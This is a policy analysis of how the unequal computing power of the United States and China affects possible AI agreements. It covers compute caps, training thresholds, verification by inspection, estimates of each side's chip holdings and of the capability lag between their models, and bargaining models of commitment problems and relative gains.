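# Unequal Computing Power and the Prospects for US–China Agreements on AI

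## What an AI agreement could limit, and why unequal holdings matter

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and each treats it as a source of economic and military strength. Some researchers and public figures want the two governments to agree on limits. Their concerns include AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the possibility that people lose control of very capable systems. The United States has far more of the specialised chips and data centres that AI depends on, so any agreement would start from an unequal position. How much this inequality would hinder an agreement depends on what the agreement would limit and what each side would have to show the other to prove compliance.

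### Chips, data centres and training

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for computer graphics. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, which are large sites full of networked servers. *Compute* is shorthand for the computing capacity used to build and run AI systems, including the chips, the data centres that house them and the power they draw.

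Developers first need compute to train a model, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model makes fewer mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, the main stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

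Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, is separate from training and happens every time someone asks the model a question. A single answer takes only a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular product answers questions constantly, and newer "reasoning" systems use extra compute on intermediate steps before answering. Developers also use a good deal of compute for research. A state with more compute can therefore train a larger model, run more copies of it and test more ideas for the next one.

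Discussions of limits often use two units. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is usually measured in total FLOP. These totals are written as powers of ten, such as 10²⁴, which is a one followed by 24 zeros. FLOP per second measures how fast a chip or data centre works. It relates to total FLOP as a car's speed relates to the distance it has driven.

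The other unit, the H100-equivalent, measures holdings. It converts a stock of AI chips into the number of H100s, GPUs made by the American company Nvidia, that would have the same total performance. In Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), for example, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, because each can perform about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100. The conversion uses only peak arithmetic speed and doesn't account for differences in memory or in the links between chips.

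An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second at its peak. If a developer gets half of that in practice, a thousand H100s would take about twelve days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and sixteen would take about two years.

Developers gather so many chips together partly for speed and partly because a large model does not fit in one machine's memory. According to *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the developer splits the work among thousands of chips, which must exchange intermediate results throughout the run, and this exchange can take so long that it becomes the main bottleneck. In one common arrangement, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process a different share of the data, then combine their adjustments to the model before continuing. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, reports that the usual design assumes delays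 of a few microseconds between chips and links that carry hundreds of gigabits a second. Light travels only about two kilometres through optical fibre in ten microseconds, so the chips have to be close together.

"In one place" can mean several neighbouring buildings, though, joined by a single network like the one *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes. Each copy of the model stays within one building or a section of it, and other copies run next door, because traffic between copies tolerates more delay than traffic within a copy. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across more than one data centre. The difficulty of getting enough electricity at a single site pushes other companies the same way. The number of sites matters for any agreement because inspectors can find one enormous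 site much more easily than a dozen modest ones.

### What the rules would limit, and what inspectors would check

A **capacity cap** limits how much compute a state may own or add. A treaty might, for instance, let each side install no more than a million H100-equivalents a year. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight published proposals for international AI agreements or for ways of verifying them, and finds caps on chip production in two. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants officials to approve chip exports to China only while total American data-centre compute is at least ten times the Chinese total. This rule would also limit how much compute China may add, but Washington would impose it without China's agreement.

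To check a cap, inspectors have to count chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-technology method in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure that none leave. They also have to track newly made chips from the factory and look for undeclared ones. Inspectors do not need to know what any chip is computing, but they need a rule about whose chips count, since Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use from other companies. A state's total depends on whether the treaty counts the chips on its soil, the chips its companies own or the chips its companies rent, perhaps abroad.

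A **training threshold** limits how much compute may go into any single model, however much the state owns. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Of the four other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten found with a definite figure, two set the ban a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP.

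Here the inspectors have to find out what the chips have been used for. In one method that Scher and Thiergart discuss, each data centre records its chips' activity, inspectors check the record by rerunning some of the listed jobs, and the state shows that the unexplained hours are too few to hide a forbidden run. Inspectors could also limit the chips physically, by allowing fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips but only slow links out of it. The group could still be used to answer users' questions, but it could not contribute efficiently to a large training run.

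Neither method works unless the inspectors know where the chips are, so the draft by Scher and colleagues requires any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in a monitored facility. This is awkward for the state with less compute, because the inspections would reveal its holdings almost as fully under a threshold as under a cap, even though a threshold doesn't limit them.

A **use restriction** is a rule about what AI may be used for. For example, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that President Trump and President Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A narrower restriction would ban launching nuclear weapons without a human decision.

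Counting chips would not show whether a state keeps such a rule. Inspectors would have to examine the software in weapons and command systems and the procedures of the people who operate them. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a weapon with advanced software can look just like one without it, and that a state can change the software after inspectors leave, much faster than it could build another missile. Governments may decide to forgo inspection and accept some uncertainty about whether the other side complies.

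### Parity and the bargaining range

*Parity* means equal holdings, or equal permitted holdings, on both sides. States with equal permitted holdings can still have very unequal actual holdings. Suppose, with invented figures, that the leading state (the one with more compute) has ten units and the lagging state has two. A common ceiling of two units would produce equal holdings, but the leading state would have to dismantle or switch off eight. A common ceiling of ten would require no immediate cuts, but the leading state could no longer grow while its rival caught up. A freeze at present levels would be a capacity cap without parity, since it would preserve the ratio of five to one. The lagging state would then have reason to refuse, because it would be accepting permanent inferiority.

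A training threshold sets the same limit for both sides, but how much each gives up depends on where the limit is. If it is higher than the lagging state could reach, it restricts only the leading state. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose is low enough to restrict both. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The leading state would keep its larger stock of chips and could run more copies of the permitted models, but it could no longer use that stock to train a bigger model than its rival. The effect of use restrictions depends much less on holdings. A requirement to keep a human in charge of launch decisions restricts a state in the same way however much computing power it has, so such restrictions may be easier to agree on.

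A deal is possible only if the *bargaining range*, the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal, is not empty. Suppose the two states are negotiating only over the permitted ratio of the leading state's compute to the lagging state's. If the leading state would accept any ratio of at least three to one, and the lagging state any ratio up to five to one, then the range runs from three to one to five to one. If the leading state insists on at least six to one, the range is empty, and neither skill nor goodwill will produce an agreement on those terms. Inspection requirements can also empty the range, because a state that would accept four to one may still prefer no deal if proving compliance means opening its data centres to a rival.

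### Two negotiators

Imagine an American and a Chinese negotiator with a draft in front of them that caps compute at equal levels and provides for inspections.

An agreement would ask the United States to give up a lead it has paid for, with no guarantee that it could win the lead back if the agreement broke down. Scher and colleagues, who favour a halt to the most advanced development, list among the drawbacks of their own draft that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". For opponents, this is the main objection. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants limits because it is behind and gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up.

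Her Chinese counterpart has less to lose from the cap and may even welcome it, but the inspections are a problem for him. To prove that his country is under the cap, he has to let the United States see how far under it is, where the chips are and perhaps how well they work. An adversary could use that knowledge to plan export controls, judge how hard to press in a crisis or choose targets in a war. Lamberth and Scharre describe the same risk for weapons inspections in general. The American also has secrets to protect, but the inspectors' total would mostly confirm an advantage that the world already knows about.

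A government may raise any of these objections sincerely, or because it opposes any deal and finds it more convenient to complain about a clause. Dodge and Hochberg's argument shows how easily an objection to one term can be confused with opposition to any agreement. Their complaint that limits favour the side that is behind sounds like an objection to parity, which a more generous ratio might meet. But no ratio would satisfy them, because they also expect China to cheat, consider effective verification impossible and want the United States to restrict its adversaries' access to the technology without their cooperation.

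R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* favours talking to Beijing but not signing an agreement. It warns that an agreement would constrain the side that honours it, and that AI has nothing like the tonnage of warships for inspectors to measure. The lack of a measure is a serious problem for a rule about what models can do, but a weaker objection to a cap on computing capacity, because inspectors can count chips.

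A Chinese refusal to admit inspectors would be just as ambiguous, since a government afraid of exposing its weakness and a government planning to cheat would both refuse. Changing the terms can help distinguish between these motives. If the United States objects to parity, its opposition should weaken when the draft preserves some of its lead or replaces the cap with a rule that does not restrict holdings. If China objects to exposure, its opposition should weaken when inspectors learn only whether the country is within the limit. If a government still refuses after every such change, its refusal probably has another cause. Even this test can mislead, because a government may offer a concession in public when it is confident that the other side will reject it. Official statements are therefore weak evidence on their own. They are more informative when considered alongside what each government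 has rejected, what it requested instead, and whether a state in its position would have had good reason to refuse.

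## Measurements of the compute gap

The size of the United States' lead over China in AI depends on what is measured. By recorded ownership, five American companies held about thirteen times as much computing power at the end of 2025 as all Chinese companies together. Nvidia will produce about twenty-five times as much computing power in 2026 as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The best Chinese models reach a given level of ability roughly eight months after the best American ones. Most comparisons leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

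### Chips owned

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owned the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held more than 70% of the total computing power. Google alone held about a quarter, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. All Chinese companies together held just over 5%.

Epoch AI, a research group, can't count the chips directly, so it estimates how many each maker has sold, mainly from financial reports, and divides them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large orders. As the group explains in *AI Chip Owners*, it accounts for uncertain inputs by having a computer pick a plausible value for each one at random, calculate the total, and repeat this many times. The median is the headline figure, and the central 90% of results form the error range. For the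 chips that Google designs for itself, the estimate is almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

The Chinese figure excludes smuggled and rented chips, as well as chips from every Chinese maker except Huawei. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the output of the other makers, including Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon, at about 200,000 H100-equivalents to date. But measuring in H100-equivalents probably overstates what Chinese chips can do, because the unit is based on rated speed and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia.

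Customs records offer a partial check, as they show where chips went rather than who owns them. From these records and data on domestic production, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

### Smuggled chips

American export controls bar the sale of the most advanced chips to China, but smugglers bring some in through third countries. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had arrived this way by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in China. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the smuggled share could be as low as a fifth or more than half.

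Epoch estimated the same quantity from both ends of the trade. At the export end, indictments and press investigations allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. About nine-tenths of that total comes from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch discounts the total somewhat because courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. The scaling affects the estimate most and rests on little evidence. Epoch assumes that investigators have detected between 10% and 80% of the trade, with a central guess of 25%, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

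At the Chinese end, journalists have interviewed dealers who sell banned chips. Epoch multiplies the likely number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), and adds an allowance for buyers who don't use a dealer. This gives 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The published estimate combines the two results and gives more weight to the export end because the indictments there contain actual quantities.

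Other researchers have reached similar totals, but their agreement is weaker support than it appears because the estimates are not independent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in 140,000 chips in 2024. Epoch borrowed its dealer method from that study, and ChinaTalk based its total of 452,000 H100-equivalents on the same figure. The estimates also change considerably as new cases emerge. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of the Supermicro indictment alone.

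Trade statistics are a more independent source. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. The difference is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. There is direct documentary proof for far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese procurement records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about half a year.

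### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese developer can also use advanced chips without importing them, for example by renting time in a data centre in Malaysia. American rules generally allowed this as of April 2026. If Oracle rents out the chips, Epoch's ownership figures count them as Oracle's, so they add to the American total even though a Chinese company is using them.

ChinaTalk tried to estimate all the computing power that Chinese companies can use, whether in China or abroad. It combined sales data, much of it from Epoch, with a simulation of overseas clusters based on tender documents and press reports. The largest uncertain item was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves Oracle and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

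| Source of chips | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 2.0 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 7.0 |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 3.0 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 2.7 |

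The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high figures. This is too wide if the errors are independent, since all four are unlikely to be low, or high, at once. A colleague at ChinaTalk also arrived at about 2.8 million in a separate estimate based on the compute China would need to train and serve its models.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating with distant sites. This objection seems weak, since the chips in a training run need fast links to one another but not to a developer in Beijing. A reader of the article suggested a likelier obstacle, China's restrictions on sending its users' data abroad.

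The ratio of American to Chinese computing power depends heavily on which chips a treaty would count. Based on recorded ownership, the ratio was about thirteen to one at the end of 2025, with the five big American companies representing the United States. Adding smuggled chips to the Chinese side lowers it to about eight to one, and adding rented chips as well lowers it to about five to one.

### A larger error on the Chinese side

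Epoch's estimate is less certain for smuggled chips in China than for Google's own chips. The top of its range is more than five times the bottom for smuggled chips, but about one and a half times the bottom for Google's. American technology companies report their spending to shareholders, while Chinese buyers of banned chips have strong reasons to hide theirs. For this reason, Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated their figures for Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound. They also left China out of a chart of planned clusters because they had too little information.

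Official Chinese figures leave the size of the gap uncertain. A comment under the ChinaTalk article cites a government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations). That is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, or about half that if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster.

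Satellite images help measure large sites, but they show buildings rather than chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia held 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. The analysts took moving cooling fans and parked cars as signs that buildings were in use, and estimated the power supply from the cooling equipment. To estimate the number of chips, they had to assume which models Huawei had installed and that about 76% of the racks were full. An inspector could count the chips directly, but inspections might be unwelcome, partly because they could reveal smuggled chips.

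American cloud companies hold some of the missing data on how much compute China uses. ChinaTalk asked the four major ones how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer. The US government could require them to report this, and it wouldn't need an agreement with Beijing to do so.

The United States is still clearly ahead. Even at the top of ChinaTalk's range, which includes every rented and smuggled chip, the five American companies would own about three times as much compute as all Chinese companies can use.

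### Chips added each year

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. The average Nvidia chip is also about seven times as powerful by its specifications. In H100-equivalents, the estimates are 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, which puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's. At the extremes of the error ranges, it is no more than 6%.

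Epoch based its Huawei estimate on the supply of memory. The fastest AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked in layers beside the processor to deliver data quickly. Chinese factories are only starting to make it in quantity. Epoch added up the chips that each source of memory could support: 750,000 with slower memory, 430,000 with foreign high-bandwidth memory stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, 240,000 with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, and 80,000 with newly smuggled supplies. The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of Huawei's plans.

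Huawei's and Nvidia's chip sales are imperfect measures of their countries' computing power. Nvidia sells to the whole world, including China, and it is not the only American supplier. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's chip shipments came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Huawei will make all year. China also has other chipmakers and still imports chips.

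Sales inside China give a different impression. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports figures for the first half of 2026 from IDC, a market-research company. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit, Cambricon, Baidu's chip unit and Hygon shared another 19% of the market. To reach Epoch's estimate for the year, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 chips in the second half, about 60% more than in the first.

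These figures show Chinese suppliers gaining ground at home, but they are a poor measure of computing power because IDC counts units. Nvidia's H20, a model weakened to satisfy export rules, has only about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its H200. If all of Nvidia's 678,000 chips were H20s, they would add about 100,000 H100-equivalents to China's stock. If all were H200s, they would add nearly 680,000. The comparison also depends on how the chips are used. The H20 has plenty of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at answering users' questions.

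### Months of lag between models

Researchers measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones by giving both the same tests and finding how long ago an American model first matched the best current Chinese model. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of fourteen.

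CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading US models. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On one published mathematics competition, DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to published tests, deliberately or not, so private tests are better evidence. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw any results. A gap of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a typical task that DeepSeek's model had.

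Two months later the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to an American model from December 2025, a lag of six months, and similar in cyberattack skills to a model from February 2026, a lag of four months. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best models whose weights anyone can download have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights and most leading American ones do not, so this lag is a rough proxy for the gap between the two countries.

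Matching a result once is easier than matching it reliably. NIST (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, succeeded in one of ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network. The two best American models succeeded in six and seven.

Some of the spread comes from differing definitions of lag. Companies release models at intervals, so a new Chinese model usually scores somewhere between two American ones. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that comparing it with either one overstates or understates the delay. A trend line through each country's models avoids this problem but smooths over sudden jumps. All these methods compare only released models, and a developer may have a better unreleased one.

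News reports often give the gap as a percentage of test scores instead. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. These percentages tend to shrink as both sides approach full marks, even if the delay in months stays the same.

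### Why the compute gap and the capability lag differ

Quarterly worldwide sales of compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a twenty-five-fold gap equals about three and a half years of growth. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) similarly projects that Huawei will stay around four years behind in both chip performance and output. Chinese models, however, are only months behind American ones.

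One reason is that a single training run needs only a small part of a country's chips. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the best Chinese models of late 2025, with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even at a fifth of their peak speed, three thousand H100s could do that in about six weeks. China has well over a million H100-equivalents, so its total stock did not limit this run, though Moonshot's access to good chips may have. Much of the American stock, meanwhile, is used for other work. Google and Meta use their chips to choose advertisements and recommend videos as well as to develop new models.

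Extra training compute also improves models less than one might expect. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145. Grok 4, an American model released four months earlier, scored 147 with roughly 120 times as much compute, and GPT-5 scored 150 with about 16 times as much. Epoch marks both American compute figures as speculative, but the difference in compute would still be wide even if they were far off. Developers who start later can use better methods, and those with few chips have a strong reason to look for ways to use less compute.

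Trailing developers can also learn from the leader's models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers, and it can shorten a lag, but it requires a stronger model to learn from. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, though analysts think this explains only part of the companies' progress.

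Chinese developers do not rely on Huawei for their most demanding work. According to Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, Chinese chips had passed half of China's AI chip market by July 2026, but Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models. Imported, smuggled and rented Nvidia chips narrow the compute gap for this training, where it would otherwise do the most harm to Chinese developers.

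A shortage of compute probably affects how widely a country can use AI more than it affects the country's best test score. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Lower prices in China may account for some of that difference.

### Whether the gap is widening

The gap in chips is widening. The five American companies' share of world compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the Chinese share fell. Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory will probably run out in 2026. If Huawei then has to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI expects its output to fall from almost 4% of Nvidia's now to about 1% in 2028.

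China's own industry is nevertheless improving. If only chips with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory are counted, Huawei's disadvantage relative to Nvidia is projected to shrink from a factor of nearly 200 in 2026 to about 100 in 2028. Under optimistic assumptions about memory factories, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Even smuggling in ten times the domestic supply of memory, which Epoch considers implausible, would bring Huawei to only about 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

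The lag between models has no such clear trend. It was eight months in CAISI's spring test and six in its summer one, a difference that release timing could easily explain. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the lag might grow to as much as nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

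American export policy could change the balance of chips faster than Chinese production could. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in a single year would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, and would more than double the stock now in the country. The United States instead tightened its chip rules in November 2026. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who favours strict controls, argues that much tighter rules could extend the American lead in models from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four (McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*). He gives no calculation for this, and there is reason to doubt it because national chip stocks have so far been only weakly linked to model quality. But controls that also cut off rented chips and distillation would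 restrict China more than any it has yet faced.

A war or blockade around Taiwan, where the company that makes Nvidia's chips is based, would hurt both the United States and China. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

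## Bargaining models of why the leading state resists caps

Suppose the leading state has 80 units of compute and the lagging state has 10, which is roughly the ratio between the United States and China if China's total includes smuggled chips. The table shows how five possible rules would change the two stocks over five years, assuming that the lagging state adds 10 units a year whenever the rule allows it and that the leader holds as much as the rule permits.

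| Rule | Leading state after five years | Lagging state after five years | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling of 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Equal ceiling of 80 | 80 | 60 | 1.3 | 20 |
| Freeze | 80 | 10 | 8.0 | 70 |
| Both cut by 50%, then hold | 40 | 5 | 8.0 | 35 |
| Both add 10 a year | 130 | 60 | 2.2 | 70 |

Both equal ceilings make parity permanent, the low one immediately and the high one after seven years. The 50% cut makes the lead permanent, as a freeze does. Equal additions keep the leader 70 units ahead permanently, but this advantage matters less as the stocks grow. After twenty years, the leader's stock is only about 1.3 times its rival's.

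The leader will compare each rule with what it expects to happen without a deal. If it expects to have 800 units in five years and its rival to have 50, even a freeze would leave it worse off, because it would keep its present lead of eight to one instead of reaching sixteen to one. The American lead in chips was still widening in 2026, so Washington could regard every rule in the table as a concession.

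### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why rational governments may still fail to settle. They may disagree about who is stronger because each side hides what it knows. They may also face a **commitment problem**, in which a deal fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break or reopen it, and no higher authority can enforce it. In Fearon's account, a declining state may then attack even if it does not expect its rival to attack, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once the rival is stronger.

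Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when a shift in power leads to war. To avoid war, a state that is weak now but growing has to offer its rival at least as much as the rival could win by fighting today. The most it can offer is everything it has now, plus whatever share of the future it would still be willing to hand over once it is strong. If that is not enough, the rival fights while it still has the advantage. For states that care a great deal about the future, bargaining breaks down when Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*, where Δ is the expected rise in the growing state's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the prize that fighting would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, bargaining breaks down when the rise exceeds 25 percentage points.

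Fearon's and Powell's reasoning about war also applies to AI if the leader's alternative to a deal is to keep racing while it is ahead. Under the equal ceiling of 80, the lagging state might promise something in return for the right to catch up, such as better terms of trade. Once it has its 80 units, it can demand new terms, because the leader has lost the advantage that gave it a reason to keep its promise. Racing also wastes much less than war, which makes a breakdown more likely. If racing wasted only 5% of the prize, an expected shift of just over five points would be enough to cause one.

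This argument applies to rules that let the lagging state catch up. It has much less force against a freeze, which holds the source of the shift in power steady. Fearon also observed that a rising state can gain by limiting its own new strength, since its rival then has less reason to attack. In chips, the United States is currently the rising state. China may therefore doubt that an even stronger United States would honour promises made today, and may be tempted to act before the gap grows. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it is significant. A leading state that takes this risk seriously has a reason to cap its own computing power.

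Compute is also awkward to bargain over because whoever gains some of it is in a stronger position for the next round of talks. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied this problem using territory. In each round of his model, one state proposes a new border and the other accepts it or goes to war. Each state's odds of winning a war depend on how much land it held in the previous round. Fearon proved that the two states never fight, provided that a small transfer of land changes the odds only slightly. The side under pressure gives up land gradually, in amounts small enough that it prefers each loss to fighting.

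The result can fail if the odds jump, as they might when one side gains a mountain pass. Powell later showed that a small jump isn't enough to make it fail if war always destroys a fixed share of the prize. If that share is one fifth, the jump again has to be about 25 points.

Chips are easier to divide than territory such as a mountain pass, and a treaty could lower the permitted ratio of the leader's compute to its rival's from 8.0 to 7.9. Whether power would shift as smoothly is much less clear. If more compute brings steady improvement, the leader can concede a little at a time and stop if its rival misbehaves. But with enough compute, AI systems may be able to take over AI research and improve much faster than everyone else's. A leader that believes this will try to keep its rival well below that threshold, and gradual concessions will not reassure it.

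The final division in Fearon's model depends on how sensitive the odds of victory are to resources. If they are not very sensitive, almost any starting point leads to a rough balance. But if they are very sensitive, the larger state squeezes out the smaller one over many rounds, and a tiny change can upset any balance between them. In that case, an equal cap would put the two states at this unstable balance, where a small hidden stock of chips does the most damage.

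A treaty meant to last also gives both sides more reason to bargain hard over the ratio. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) treats cooperation as two linked problems, first agreeing on terms and then enforcing them. An agreement is easier to enforce when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a cheater loses more future cooperation. But the states will also live with the terms for longer, so they have more to gain by holding out for better ones.

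### Relative gains

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, political scientists debated whether states refuse beneficial deals because a rival would gain more. Joseph Grieco, who thought they often do, wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal as its own gain minus *k* times the amount by which its partner's gain exceeds its own. The number *k* measures how much the state minds gaining less than its partner.

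Suppose an equal ceiling is worth 3 to the leader, because it makes a disaster less likely, and 6 to the lagging state, which becomes safer and also catches up. With *k* at 0.5, the leader subtracts half the gap of 3, values the deal at 1.5 and signs. With *k* above 1, it refuses, even though refusing leaves it in more danger. It would accept a freeze worth 3 to each side at any value of *k*.

Duncan Snidal replied that such worries fade when many states are involved, since a state that falls behind one partner may gain on several others. His argument does little to ease these worries for an AI agreement, which would mainly involve two powers.

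Robert Powell objected to treating *k* as a fixed preference. In his model in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), states care only about their own gains, but a partner that gains more can turn its advantage into military strength and use it. States therefore have to worry about who gains more when war is a real option, but can accept unequal gains when war would be too destructive. On this view, the leader's attitude to parity depends on what its rival could do with the extra compute. Nuclear weapons would make a war between the United States and China extremely destructive, which should make unequal gains easier to accept. They would be harder to accept if states believed that AI could cancel out nuclear deterrence or win a conflict without open war.

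### How long a pause can hold

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan asked how long two rivals would voluntarily keep to a pause in frontier AI development, partly to test Plan A, a proposal for a US–China pause from 2035 to 2040. In Gan's model, both countries stop trying to make their AI more capable but keep acquiring chips, so the pause is not a capacity cap. The model still shows what a leader risks by pausing development.

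To calculate each country's payoffs, Gan assigns a value of 1 to survival and 4 to full strategic control. The two countries split control equally if both pause or both advance. Gan assumes that the chance of a catastrophe that wipes out these values is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one advances and 40% if both do. Development lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| What happens | Payoff to the country | Calculation |
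|---|---|---|
| It advances and its rival does not answer | 3.2 | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 |
| Both pause | 2.5 | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 |
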